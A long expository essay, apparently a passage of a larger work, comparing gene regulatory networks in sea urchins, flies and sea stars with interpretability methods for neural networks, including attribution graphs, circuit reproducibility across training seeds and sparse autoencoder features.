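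The researchers knew every connection between the model's neurons, but a diagram of them would have been very hard to read because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate a calculation instead of reconstructing the activity it receives. Here it imitated the blocks that process each token between the attention heads. A feature in one layer can contribute to the output of several later layers. The researchers then replaced the original blocks with the transcoder to make a "replacement model".

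The next step is to run a prompt and hold some parts of the calculation fixed. As rakaar explains in *Paper of the Day*, the researchers freeze the shares of attention that each head gives to each token, along with the factors the model uses to rescale its activity. With these fixed, the effect of one feature on another is linear:

contribution of A to B = activation of A × strength of the connection from A to B

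The contributions to a feature can therefore be added up. If the "Austin" feature receives an input of 10 on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, 5 might come from the "Texas" feature, 3 from the "capital" feature, and 2 from an error term. The error term is the difference between what the original blocks did on this prompt and what the transcoder predicted, so the graph would leave a fifth of the input unexplained. Because a complete graph is too large to read, the researchers remove weak contributions and group similar features by hand.

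Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, picks out an example in which the model uses similar circuits when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the graph for each prompt, features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness, and these are mostly the same features in all three languages. Other features represent the language and help select "big", "grand" or the Chinese word. To test this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms. The model then gave a word meaning something like "small", whichever language the prompt was in.

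### What the graphs leave out

The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, according to nanxingw's summary of *Circuit Tracing*. The published examples come from the prompts where it worked, so they don't show how understandable the model is on average. The researchers judged which results were satisfying, so the quarter doesn't measure a share of the model's computation. Even a satisfying graph can have large error terms.

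Some of the gaps result from freezing attention. A graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the attention head attended to that token. For an induction head, that reason is the most important part. In "the cat ... the", the graph would show information about "cat" reaching the second "the", but not that the head attended to "cat" because the word before it was also "the".

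Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing step. A head's preference for one token over another depends on how well the features at the two positions match, so it can be broken into pairs:

attention score = sum over pairs of (activation at the current token × activation at the earlier token × strength of the match)

In the induction example, a large part of the score should come from the pair "this token is *the*" and "the previous token was *the*". This explains where the head attends in terms of features, just as the rest of the graph explains the output.

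Suppression is harder to read from a graph, as the double-negative gate shows. A diagram of only the active genes in a single micromere would include Pmar1 and the skeleton genes but omit the link between them, HesC, because it is off. Attribution graphs have the same problem because they include only the features that are active on the prompt, so a feature that another one keeps off doesn't appear. Biologists found HesC by comparing micromeres with other cells and by disturbing both. Interpretability researchers can likewise compare graphs for prompts on which a suspected feature is on with graphs for prompts on which it is off.

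Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind later worked together to replicate and extend the method, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report on the interpretability site Neuronpedia.

More recently, Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that a feature's downstream connections predict whether the feature will steer the model's behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. If the result holds up, researchers could use a wiring diagram to predict the effects of interventions they have not yet tried, much as Peter and colleagues did with the sea urchin.

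### Known parts and known connections

Davidson's group knew what the parts of its diagram were. A gene is a particular stretch of DNA, so two laboratories that study *gcm* are studying the same thing. HesC was missing from the diagram for a while, but biologists knew that they were looking for a gene. They didn't know which genes controlled which, and they needed hundreds of experiments to find out.

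Interpretability researchers know every connection from the start, because they can read each weight and calculate exactly how one neuron affects the next. But they have to find the parts. Neurons are poor candidates, and features depend on the transcoder used to find them, whereas the sea urchin's genes don't depend on the biologist's instruments. A second transcoder, trained with a different seed, might divide the same activity into different features and so produce a different diagram of the same model.

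The two kinds of diagram also differ in scope. The sea urchin network applies to every cell in the regions it covers, at every hour up to gastrulation, and the same links explain why different cells use different genes. An attribution graph applies to only one prompt, so researchers have to compare many graphs to find out whether a link holds generally or just happened to matter once.

A correct output also means less from an attribution graph than from the Boolean model. The graph's error terms make up for whatever the transcoder missed, so the graph reproduces the neural network's answer on its own prompt by construction. The Boolean model had no such correction and could fail, as it did with *wnt8*.

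Even a model that succeeds without corrections may have the wrong mechanism. Davidson wrote that one of the worst fallacies in biological modelling is to assume that a model which simulates a process "must represent how it works". His example was Hans Meinhardt's model of how fly embryos form stripes, which had chemicals spread, react and form a regular pattern by themselves. The model reproduced the stripes very well, but experiments on the fly's DNA showed that the embryo uses separate instructions to place individual stripes. A replacement model could likewise produce the same answers as a language model through a different mechanism.

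So researchers in both fields have to confirm links by experiment. In an embryo, a link from A to C is well supported if blocking A changes C and destroying A's attachment site in C's control DNA has the same effect on C. The second experiment can cut one link while leaving both genes intact because each gene has its own control DNA.

In a language model, researchers should change feature A in the original model, not just in the replacement, and check that feature C and the output change as the graph predicts. Swapping the features for opposites with those for synonyms was one such test. To check that the effect is direct, researchers can hold everything between A and C at its normal value while changing A. This serves the same purpose as mutating an attachment site but is much easier. Cutting the link permanently would be harder, because the same weights also carry many other links.

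Neither experiment shows that A and C are the right parts. A biologist who has shown that *gcm* activates *gatae* doesn't also need to show that *gcm* is a gene, but an interpretability researcher does need evidence that the features are the right parts, such as finding the same features with a separately trained transcoder and showing that random patterns of equal strength don't have the same effect. The link should also hold on new prompts that contain both features. For the purple sea urchin, Martik and colleagues report that more than one laboratory has validated most of the links. The groups on Neuronpedia replicated the method for making attribution graphs, but that does not yet provide the same kind of support for individual links.

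## Why a wiring diagram does not fix behaviour

Even when every link in a wiring diagram is correct, the same diagram can describe systems that behave differently. Suppose two genes repress each other, and let x and y be the amounts of their proteins in a cell. A simple model is

dx/dt = a/(1 + y²) − x

dy/dt = a/(1 + x²) − y

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the amounts change. On the right, the first term is production, which falls as the other protein builds up, and the second is breakdown. The number a is the rate at which a cell makes either protein when the other is absent.

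If a is 4, the cell can settle into either of two stable states. In one, x is about 3.73 and y is about 0.27, and in the other these values are swapped. Whichever protein starts ahead stays ahead, so biologists call this circuit a toggle switch. If a is 1.5, the cell always settles into the same state, with both amounts at about 0.86, wherever it starts.

The change comes at a = 2. When nothing is changing, x(1 + y²) and y(1 + x²) both equal a, which means that

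(x − y)(1 − xy) = 0

Either the two amounts are equal or their product is 1. If the product is 1, the amounts add up to a, and two different positive numbers whose product is 1 always add up to more than 2. The switch therefore works only if a is greater than 2. (Above that value the cell can also balance with equal amounts, but the slightest disturbance tips it one way or the other.)

The wiring diagram is the same for every value of a. A Boolean model like the one for the sea urchin would not capture the difference either. With the rules x = NOT y and y = NOT x, one gene can stay on and the other off no matter how weak the repression is.

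A wiring diagram leaves out more than the strength of the links. Jaeger and Monk (2021) point out in *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* that behaviour also depends on conditions outside the network, and that adding a single link can completely change what a small network can do.

### The gap genes of the fly

The gap genes are one of the best-studied real examples. Mutants in these genes lack a large stretch of the body. Four gap genes pattern the trunk of the fruit fly: *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*. Each makes a transcription factor, and these factors mostly repress the other gap genes. At this stage the embryo is a single layer of nuclei at the surface of the egg. Biologists give the position of a nucleus as a percentage of the embryo's length, measured from the head end.

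The gap genes respond to proteins encoded by the mother's genes. Bicoid is most concentrated at the head end and declines towards the tail, while Caudal is more concentrated towards the rear. In response, each gap gene becomes active in broad bands that overlap with those of its neighbours.

Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, used the following model for the amount g of each gap protein in each nucleus:

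dg/dt = R × φ(u) − λ × g

u = weighted sum of the four gap proteins + weighted sum of Bicoid and Caudal + h

φ(u) = ½ × (1 + u/√(u² + 1))

R is the maximum rate of production, λ is the rate of breakdown, and h is the gene's baseline activity. A protein with a positive weight activates the gene, and one with a negative weight represses it. The function φ turns the total input, u, into a fraction of the maximum production. This fraction is 0.5 when u is 0, about 0.95 when u is 2, and about 0.05 when u is −2.

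This is the form of a recurrent neural network, in which the units' outputs return as inputs to the same units through the same weights. Mjolsness, Sharp and Reinitz proposed it in 1991 as a "connectionist" model of development, an older term for neural network models. Researchers also found the weights by something like training. A program adjusted them until the model matched measurements of gap proteins in real embryos, although it used a random search instead of gradient descent.

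In *Reverse Engineering the Gap Gene Network of Drosophila melanogaster*, Perkins, Jaeger and colleagues (2006) developed a method that can fit either smooth equations like these or on-or-off rules to the gap gene data. *Finding gene network topologies for given biological function with recurrent neural network* describes training a recurrent network on a single snapshot of the pattern to find possible wirings, then comparing them with the wiring biologists had established over decades. Verd and colleagues' model had the advantage of agreeing with both earlier genetic experiments and the measured pattern.

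The model covers 41 nuclei, from 35% to 75% of the embryo's length. Earlier studies had found that the pattern forms even if gap proteins cannot spread between nuclei, so the researchers left out this spread. Each nucleus is therefore a separate system with four changing quantities. All the nuclei have the same weights and differ only in their maternal proteins and starting amounts.

Even so, they behave in two different ways. In front of 52%, the borders between the bands stay in place. A nucleus there has more than one stable state, like the toggle switch with a = 4, and settles towards one of them. Behind 52%, the bands drift towards the head. The nuclei don't move, but in each one, gap genes take over from one another in sequence. In the model, such a nucleus has only one stable state and spirals towards it, much as a pendulum swings back and forth before coming to rest.

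### Subcircuits that share genes

A structural module is a group of parts with many connections to one another and few to the rest of the network. The gap gene network has none, because it is small and almost every gene affects the others. Verd and colleagues therefore looked for dynamical modules, which are groups of parts that together produce one distinct behaviour and may share parts with other groups. No nucleus expresses more than three of the four gap genes during the period they studied, so they suspected that each nucleus could do without one of the genes.

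For each nucleus, they ran the full model from the start of this period. Then they deleted one gene and all its links, reran the model from the same starting amounts, and compared the protein levels from the two runs at eight time points. If the levels were almost the same, that nucleus did not need the gene.

| Position | Gene not needed | Remaining genes | Borders between bands |
|---|---|---|---|
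| 35–47% | *knirps* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* | Stay in place |
| 49–59% | *giant* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* | Stay in place in front of 52%, drift behind it |
| 61–75% | *hunchback* | *Krüppel*, *knirps*, *giant* | Drift |

All three subcircuits have the same wiring. Two of the genes strongly repress each other, as in the toggle switch. The three genes also form a weaker ring in which each represses the next. If the first gene becomes more active, the second becomes less active and the third more active, which brings the first back down. This delayed correction can make the genes' activity oscillate. Biologists call the combination an AC/DC circuit. It is one of the simplest gene circuits that can act either as a switch or as an oscillator.

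The researchers then ran each subcircuit by itself. The subcircuits reproduced the full model's behaviour well between 35% and 63% of the way along the embryo. Further back, the third subcircuit failed to switch from expressing *Krüppel* and *knirps* to expressing *knirps* and *giant*. This switch may also require a fourth subcircuit, which lies mostly outside the part of the embryo that the model covers.

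The middle subcircuit has the same genes, links and weights on both sides of 52%, but it behaves differently on each side because of Bicoid. When the researchers set the level of Bicoid by hand, the subcircuit had two stable states above about 15 units and only one below. Changing the level of Caudal did not move the boundary. So even a reader who had a diagram with the exact strength of every link could not predict what one of these nuclei does without also knowing how much Bicoid it contained.

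Changing the strength of a link can also move the boundary. In the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita*, the drifting bands extend forward to about 40%, even though its Bicoid probably extends further back than the fruit fly's, which should push the boundary towards the tail. Krüppel represses *hunchback* more strongly in the scuttle fly, which could explain this. When Verd and colleagues strengthened this link in the fruit fly model, the boundary moved forward until the middle subcircuit had no switch-like region left. To move it further, into the front subcircuit, they also had to strengthen the link from Hunchback to *giant*. Their scuttle fly model was not good enough to check this explanation directly.

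All these deletions were simulated. A mutation that disables *giant* would not repeat the test, because it removes *giant* from the whole embryo from the beginning. The subcircuits also match the full model for partly different reasons. In the full model, a nucleus behind 52% would spiral even if its maternal proteins stayed constant, whereas in the subcircuits it follows almost the same path mainly because the stable state moves as the maternal proteins change.

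### Neural network circuits that share parts

A neural network may not have a separate circuit for each task, although it is convenient to think of it that way. The example of the gap genes suggests that researchers can understand a system without finding such circuits, and other work suggests that they should not expect to find them. Verd and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Jiménez's group searched by computer for gene networks that could produce two different behaviours. Some networks used separate parts for each behaviour, some used exactly the same genes and links for both, and most were somewhere in between.

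Sparse connections do not guarantee separate modules either. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, simulated the evolution of gene networks and found that sparseness was neither necessary nor sufficient for modules, though it helped when selection already favoured them. Sparse networks can also look modular by chance. Among random networks of ten genes, the usual measure of modularity averaged 0.278 for those with 20 links and 0.135 for those with 50, but both averages were close to zero when adjusted for the modularity expected by chance at each number of links. Interpretability researchers who remove weak connections from a circuit could therefore make it look modular when it is not.

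A very small neural network is enough to show how two behaviours can share all their parts. Suppose a neuron has three inputs, A, B and C, each of which is 0 or 1, and it fires if

A + B + C > 1.5

When C is 0, the neuron fires only if A and B are both on. When C is 1, it fires if either is on. Changing C from 0 to 1 therefore switches the neuron from computing "A and B" to computing "A or B", without changing its connections or weights. C plays the same role as Bicoid in the middle of the fly embryo.

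Researchers would have to test each context separately, as with a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Averaging over contexts would mislead them in the fly too, because every gap gene is necessary somewhere in the trunk.

Verd and colleagues' procedure could be adapted to language models. For one type of text at a time, researchers would find the components that make no difference and hold them at fixed values. They would then check whether the remaining components still produce the same activity in every layer, not just the same answer. They could also vary one input gradually to find where the behaviour changes, as the biologists did with Bicoid.

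This would be much harder than it was for the fly. Nuclei are arranged along the body, so biologists could easily see the boundaries between regions, whereas texts have no such natural order. Backups would also make some components look unnecessary when they are not. And the biologists had only four genes to delete, while a large model has millions of features.

Grouping components that tend to be active together would be easier. Biologists often group genes this way, but Jaeger and Monk warn that the method finds only simple correlations and misses behaviour that arises from feedback. Parts that repress each other only some of the time may show no consistent correlation.

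Separate circuits matter more to someone who wants to remove a behaviour than to someone who wants to understand it. *Krüppel* belongs to all three subcircuits and each of the other gap genes belongs to two, so deleting any of these genes would disrupt more than one subcircuit. Adjusting a link may be more precise. The model predicts that small changes in certain links would move the boundary between fixed and drifting bands without disturbing the bands' basic arrangement. Developers who want to change one of a neural network's behaviours might likewise do less damage by adjusting a connection than by deleting a component.

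### A single pass and a system that changes over time

The gap genes act on one another continuously, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. The calculations look similar. To move the gap gene model forward by a short time, a computer calculates

new amounts = old amounts + time step × rates of change

Each layer of a transformer also adds something to what it receives:

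new activity = old activity + output of the layer

The gap gene model uses the same weights at every step and can run for any number of steps. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, and later layers cannot affect earlier ones during the same pass. A toggle switch needs that kind of feedback to stay in one state, so stable states and oscillations have no exact counterpart within a pass.

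The difference is smaller than it seems, because the gap genes don't have time to settle either. Their maternal inputs keep changing, and the next stage of development soon begins. Verd and colleagues argue that biologists should therefore study the path a system takes and not assume it reaches a stable state. Interpretability researchers can also study a path from layer to layer.

Feedback does occur when a language model writes text, because each token it produces becomes part of the input to the next pass, which uses the same weights. A small difference early in an answer can then grow or fade, and a model that keeps repeating one phrase is in something like a stable state. Training also changes the weights over many steps. The mathematics of stable states and tipping points should therefore apply more directly to long answers and to training than to a single pass.

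### Turing's theory and the fly's stripes

Meinhardt's model of the fly's stripes, which matched the pattern but had the wrong mechanism, belongs to a family of theories that began with the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing wanted to know how a nearly uniform embryo could acquire any structure. In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952, reprinted in 1990), he proposed that two chemicals could create structure by reacting with each other and spreading at different rates. He called such chemicals morphogens.

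One of his examples has only two cells. If a cell contains an amount X of the first chemical and Y of the second, reactions produce them at these rates:

first chemical: 5X − 6Y + 1

second chemical: 6X − 7Y + 1

When X and Y are both 1, nothing changes. After a small disturbance, a cell on its own would eventually return to this balance.

Now suppose the chemicals can pass between the cells, Y nine times as easily as X. By chance, one cell has X = 1.06 and Y = 1.02, while the other has X = 0.94 and Y = 0.98. In the first cell, reactions produce X and Y at rates of 0.18 and 0.22, and diffusion removes them at rates of 0.06 and 0.18. The first cell therefore gains X at a rate of 0.12 and Y at 0.04, and the second cell loses them at the same rates. The difference between the cells grows faster as it gets larger.

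Diffusion usually evens out chemical concentrations, but here it makes them more uneven because it carries away the second chemical, which inhibits the first. In a larger tissue, the same process can produce regular spots or stripes. Turing described his model as "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification".

Biologists largely ignored Turing's paper for decades, according to *Forging patterns and making waves from biology to geology* (Ball, 2015). In 1972 Meinhardt and Alfred Gierer arrived at a similar theory without knowing about his, and explained more clearly what it required. An activator has to increase its own production and that of an inhibitor, and the inhibitor has to spread faster than the activator. A patch of activator can then grow, but it prevents other patches from forming nearby.

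The fly embryo seemed a good place to look for such a pattern. After the gap genes, a gene called *even-skipped*, or *eve*, becomes active in seven regular stripes. Levine (2013) recalls in *Computing away the magic?* that researchers at first thought morphogens spreading over long distances coordinated all seven. A single mechanism would have been simple and elegant.

The evidence against this came from stretches of DNA that control individual stripes. The one for stripe 2 has 12 attachment sites for four proteins. In the standard account, Bicoid and Hunchback could activate *eve* throughout the front half of the embryo, but Giant and Krüppel repress it on either side of a narrow band. One researcher complained of the "inelegance" of this arrangement.

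Five stretches of control DNA produce the seven stripes. Even these are not completely independent, as Berrocal, Lammers and colleagues (2024) found in *Unified bursting strategies in ectopic and endogenous even-skipped expression patterns*. When they removed three of Giant's binding sites from the stripe 2 DNA, *eve* stayed active between stripes 1 and 2 only a little longer than usual. Deleting the stripe 1 DNA weakened that stripe and produced a faint extra one near the head. Making both changes activated *eve* across large areas where it is normally off, a larger effect than the two separate effects added together.

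Some of the arrows in the standard account may also be wrong. *Hunchback is counter-repressed to regulate even-skipped stripe 2 expression in Drosophila embryos* (Vincent, Staller and colleagues, 2018) reports that Hunchback does not activate stripe 2 directly, and would repress it if nearby DNA did not prevent this. Hunchback does repress *eve* through the control DNA for stripes 3 and 7. The same protein can therefore affect the same gene differently through different stretches of control DNA.

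Other insects make similar stripes differently. In the flour beetle, *eve* switches on and off repeatedly, in waves that travel forward from the rear of the embryo. Each cycle sets up two segments (Diaz-Cuadros, Pourquié and El-Sherif, 2021, *Patterning with clocks and genetic cascades*). The finished segments alone do not show whether an insect made them one after another or nearly all at once.

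Turing's mechanism does seem to operate elsewhere. In mice, proteins of the Wnt family promote hair follicles and Dkk proteins inhibit them. Mutant mice that make too much Dkk have the follicle patterns the theory predicts. Ball also describes experiments in which drugs that block Wnt or BMP signals changed the number or spacing of developing digits as a Turing model predicted. Sudderick and Glover (2024), in *Periodic pattern formation during embryonic development*, add the ridges of the palate, the villi of the intestine and human fingerprints to the likely cases. However, *Evolutionary pathway and genetic mechanisms of fin-to-limb transition in vertebrates* still presents the Turing account of digits as a hypothesis.

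Zebrafish stripes also fit the theory, but the pigment cells activate and inhibit one another through direct contact rather than through chemicals that spread between them. Mechanical forces can produce such patterns too. Cells that pull on the material around them draw in more cells, while the stiffness of the material limits how far a cluster can grow. Sudderick and Glover suggest changing the stiffness of a tissue to see whether the pattern changes, since chemical and mechanical processes may produce patterns that look the same. Mouse skin can use both methods. The upper layer normally lays down a chemical pattern for the follicles, but under certain conditions the cells beneath can form clusters without it.

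Turing was right that his mechanism could produce biological patterns, and later researchers found good evidence of it in several tissues. But they could not work out from the theory alone which patterns it explained, so they had to disturb each system and see how the pattern changed.

### A pattern predicted in trained weights

de Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025), in *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, took a similar approach to neural networks. They started from the equations of gradient descent and asked whether a network with small random weights would stay roughly uniform as it trained. For each node, or neuron, they defined

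connectivity = share of the layer's incoming weight × share of its outgoing weight

ignoring whether weights are positive or negative. In a uniform layer of ten nodes, each has a tenth of both, so its connectivity is 0.01. A node with 30% of the incoming weight and 40% of the outgoing weight has a connectivity of 0.12.

Their equation for how the connectivity r of a node changes early in training can be written as

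dr/dt ≈ r × (c − sum of c√r over all nodes in the layer)

where c is a growth rate that depends on the neighbouring layers. In a uniform layer, the sum is simply the average of c. If every node has the same c, nothing changes. But if one node has a slightly higher c than average, it gains connectivity and the others lose it. As in Turing's example, the uniform state is a balance that small differences can upset.

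Strongly connected nodes in one layer also strengthen their connections to strongly connected nodes in the next, so the theory predicts that a channel of strong connections will form from the input to the output. Later in training, a layer where the channel is narrow should tend to widen it in the layers on either side, making the channel alternate between wide and narrow from layer to layer.

The researchers tested this by training 500 networks on each of four tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, rating white wine and predicting house prices. The part of each network they studied had ten layers of roughly ten nodes. Channels formed in all four tasks, and changes in their width tended to reverse from one layer to the next. For most of the analysis, they used only the more accurate half of the networks.

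The theory also predicts that channels should not form if the starting weights already vary a lot, because the network is then not uniform to begin with. This prediction makes the test stronger. When the researchers increased the variation, the channels weakened and then disappeared, as predicted.

It is less clear whether the channels do anything useful. Some networks were accurate without them, so they are not always necessary. Networks that had trained badly lacked channels, but the bad training could have caused this lack rather than resulted from it. The number of active nodes in each layer rose and fell with the width of the channel. De Jong and colleagues suggest that this could help a network separate and then compress information, but they did not test whether changing the channel changes what the network learns.

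They argue that the theory should extend to other types of network, possibly including transformers, but their experiments used only small networks in which every node connects to every node in the next layer. The theory also assumes that error is measured as the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer, which is not the usual loss for language models.

This theory had better early evidence than Turing's did when applied to the fly, because the predicted pattern appeared in the weights and vanished under the predicted conditions. A more direct test of the mechanism would be to force the channel to stay narrow in one layer during training. If the theory is right, the channel should widen in the neighbouring layers.

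## Whether findings carry over from one organism or model to another

Most of what biologists know about the mechanisms of development comes from a handful of species, which became popular for practical reasons. Fruit flies breed in about ten days and take up little room, so Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus could raise almost 27,000 lines in a year. The worm *C. elegans* is transparent and develops the same way every time. Frogs lay large eggs that survive surgery and injection. Sea urchins release many eggs that develop in step, so researchers can collect plenty of material from every hour of development. Mice breed slowly, are expensive to keep, and carry their embryos inside the mother, but they are mammals, and since the late 1980s geneticists have been able to disable chosen genes in them.

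Species that are easy to study are not necessarily typical. The fly lays out its segments almost all at once, while the flour beetle adds them one after another. Someone who knew only *C. elegans* might conclude that a cell's ancestry settles its fate, and someone who knew only Driesch's sea urchins might conclude the opposite. Laboratories also prefer species that develop the same way under most conditions, so it is easy to overlook the influence of the environment. In many turtles, the temperature of the nest determines whether an embryo becomes male or female, but this is not true of any of the five standard species.

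Interpretability researchers have also concentrated on a few convenient models. Biderman and colleagues point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually don't know whether GPT-2 medium has it too. Even "language model" tends to mean a model of English, which often makes up at least 90% of the training text.

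### Genes inherited from a common ancestor

Major groups of animals share genes that control development, though biologists once expected each group to have its own rules. In 1978 Edward Lewis described a cluster of fly genes, now called Hox genes, that give each segment its identity. Certain mutations in Hox genes make a fly grow legs where its antennae should be. In the 1980s Bill McGinnis and others found that these genes share a short stretch of DNA, the homeobox, and used it to find related genes in many other animals, including humans. Mouse Hox genes lie along the chromosome in much the same order as the fly's, and in both animals this order matches the order of the body regions the genes control.

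In 1994 Walter Gehring's group found that *eyeless*, a gene flies need to make eyes, closely matches Pax6, which mice and humans need to make theirs. The next year, the group activated *eyeless* in the parts of fly larvae that would become legs, wings and antennae, and eyes grew there. The mouse gene had the same effect, but the extra eyes were still a fly's compound eyes, just as the frog tissue that Spemann and Schotté transplanted to a newt formed a frog's mouth.

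Flies and mice inherited these genes from a common ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago, so biologists have reason to expect that a result from one animal will hold in the other, even before they test it. But shared genes don't guarantee similar structures. *Distal-less*, for example, is active in the legs of flies, the wings of chickens and the tube feet of sea urchins.

### The sea star and the sea urchin

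Related animals can also build similar structures with different networks. *Systematic comparison of sea urchin and sea star developmental gene regulatory networks* (Cary, McCauley and colleagues, 2020) maps the genes that form a sea star's gut and internal tissues, using the same methods Davidson's laboratory used for the sea urchin. The sea star network has 42 nodes and 84 links, compared with 72 and 271 for the sea urchin. The two lineages separated around 500 million years ago.

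Three groups of genes have kept much the same wiring: one in the mesoderm, one in the gut, and one in the lining of the coelom, a body cavity. Within each group, the genes mostly activate one another, which helps keep them all on. The coelom group includes *pax6* and is wired much like the network that builds a fly's eye, so a biologist who found this circuit in an unfamiliar animal could not assume that it was building an eye.

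Sea stars, by contrast, lack the double-negative gate because they have no *pmar1* gene. In the sea urchin, Pmar1 shuts off HesC in the micromeres, which send the Delta signal to the cells around them. In the sea star, cells in the same region make both HesC and Delta at first. Delta from one cell activates HesC in its neighbours, and HesC then shuts off their Delta. As a result, cells that started out alike develop differently. Those that keep making Delta become mesenchyme, which moves into the embryo's interior, and the cells between them line the coelom.

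Blocking the Delta signal has different effects in sea urchins and sea stars. In sea urchins, cells that lie next to the micromeres and would normally become mesoderm turn on gut genes instead. When Cary and colleagues blocked the signal in sea stars, more cells became mesenchyme and fewer lined the coelom. A biologist who knew only that both animals use Delta in this region could not have predicted either result.

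The comparison between sea urchin and sea star probably makes their gene networks look more alike than they are. Cary and colleagues mostly studied genes already known from the sea urchin, so they would have missed genes that only the sea star uses. They inferred many of the links by blocking one gene and measuring others, so some links may be indirect. Interpretability researchers face the same bias if they search a new model only for circuits they know from an old one.

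### Training runs with different seeds

Separately trained networks have no common ancestor, except for models that developers copy from an existing one. If the same circuit forms in two networks without a common ancestor, similar data, architecture and training produced it each time. Findings about one such network therefore apply to another only to the extent that these shared conditions determine what forms during training.

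Wang and colleagues list the heads responsible for induction in each of their four small models. The heads in each layer are numbered from 0 to 7.

| Seed | Heads that copy from the previous token (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

The head numbers are arbitrary, because swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the model does. But two of the models use one head for each job, while the other two use a pair. On a larger scale, the models look very similar. Tokens of the same type gather in the same parts of the serpent, and all four models have a spacing fin. During training, the fin's tokens separated from the body in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues examined only the first seed closely and do not know what caused the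 difference.

The number of heads can vary much more than this. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how ten training runs of Pythia-160m, an openly available model with 160 million weights, completed sentences like the one about Mary and John. To find which heads carried the answer, the researchers replaced the outputs of a few heads at a time with outputs from a sentence that called for a different name. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model switched to the other name more than 90% of the time.

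All ten runs were between 91% and 99% accurate. One head was sufficient in two runs, two heads in four, and three heads in another three. In the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set the researchers found had five heads.

The 90% threshold exaggerates some of these differences. If the best single head works 91% of the time, the circuit has one head, but if it works 89% of the time, the circuit needs at least two, even though the models are almost the same. Other differences are too large for the threshold to explain. The best single head worked on 99.4% of sentences in one run and on only 23.6% in another.

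Small samples can also suggest differences that aren't real. With only 100 test sentences, the usual method accepted 38% of the claims about circuit size that were off by two percentage points or less.

Heads can also take over from one another during a single run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. According to Biderman and colleagues, a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues also found that the general mechanism for a task stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed.

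Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads by where they attend instead of by task. They trained most of their model designs 50 times each with different seeds. For each head in one run, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run, and calculated

stability = average similarity to the closest match in each other run

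If a head's closest matches in three other runs have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its stability is the mean, 0.7. In one eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.7 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable. The measure may overstate agreement, since two heads can have the same closest match.

Training with a form of weight decay, a small change that keeps the weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models much more stable. These models predicted text about as well as those trained without it. Developers may therefore have some influence over how well findings carry over from one run to another, whereas biologists have none over how closely one species resembles another.

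### The same model seen through different autoencoders

Autoencoders can find different features even in a single model, so features may be no easier to compare than heads, although each feature is supposed to have a recognisable meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the same language model and data and changed only the autoencoder's seed. They paired up the features from two autoencoders to maximise the pairs' overall similarity. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that adds it back to the reconstruction. They counted a pair as shared only if its two features had a similarity of at least 0.7 for each of these directions.

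For Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, the two autoencoders shared only 30% of about 131,000 features. Many of the rest had clear meanings, so each autoencoder lacked some interpretable features that the other had. As with checkpoints, a difference between two models' features may come from the autoencoders.

Sparse autoencoders learn more reproducible features when trained on more data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of a model's activity with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The autoencoders needed much less data to reconstruct the model's activity well than to learn the same features.

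Ghosh and colleagues also cite evidence that features which change with the seed contribute little to the reconstruction. Other work they cite found that sets of features from different language models span similar spaces, even when the individual features differ. If this is the right explanation, the space of a model's activity may generalise better than any particular list of features. Consistent with this, Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more similar between runs than the heads were, although they measured the two in different ways.

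### Agreement between models' predictions

Researchers can also compare what models predict and ignore their internals. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the difference between two models' predictions at a given point in a text as

divergence = sum over all possible next tokens of p × log(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities the two models give to a token. The divergence is zero if the models agree completely. If one model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.51.

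One study compared Pythia models trained from five random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Until about step 16, the models hardly differed because they all gave every token nearly the same probability. They became even more alike up to step 256, as they learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, though each was still improving. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, starting at about the time induction heads formed. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had begun.

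The models agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the". They ended up further apart on rare tokens than they had been before training. Trott has found similar phases in how models choose between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him". There too, larger models agreed sooner and more closely across seeds.

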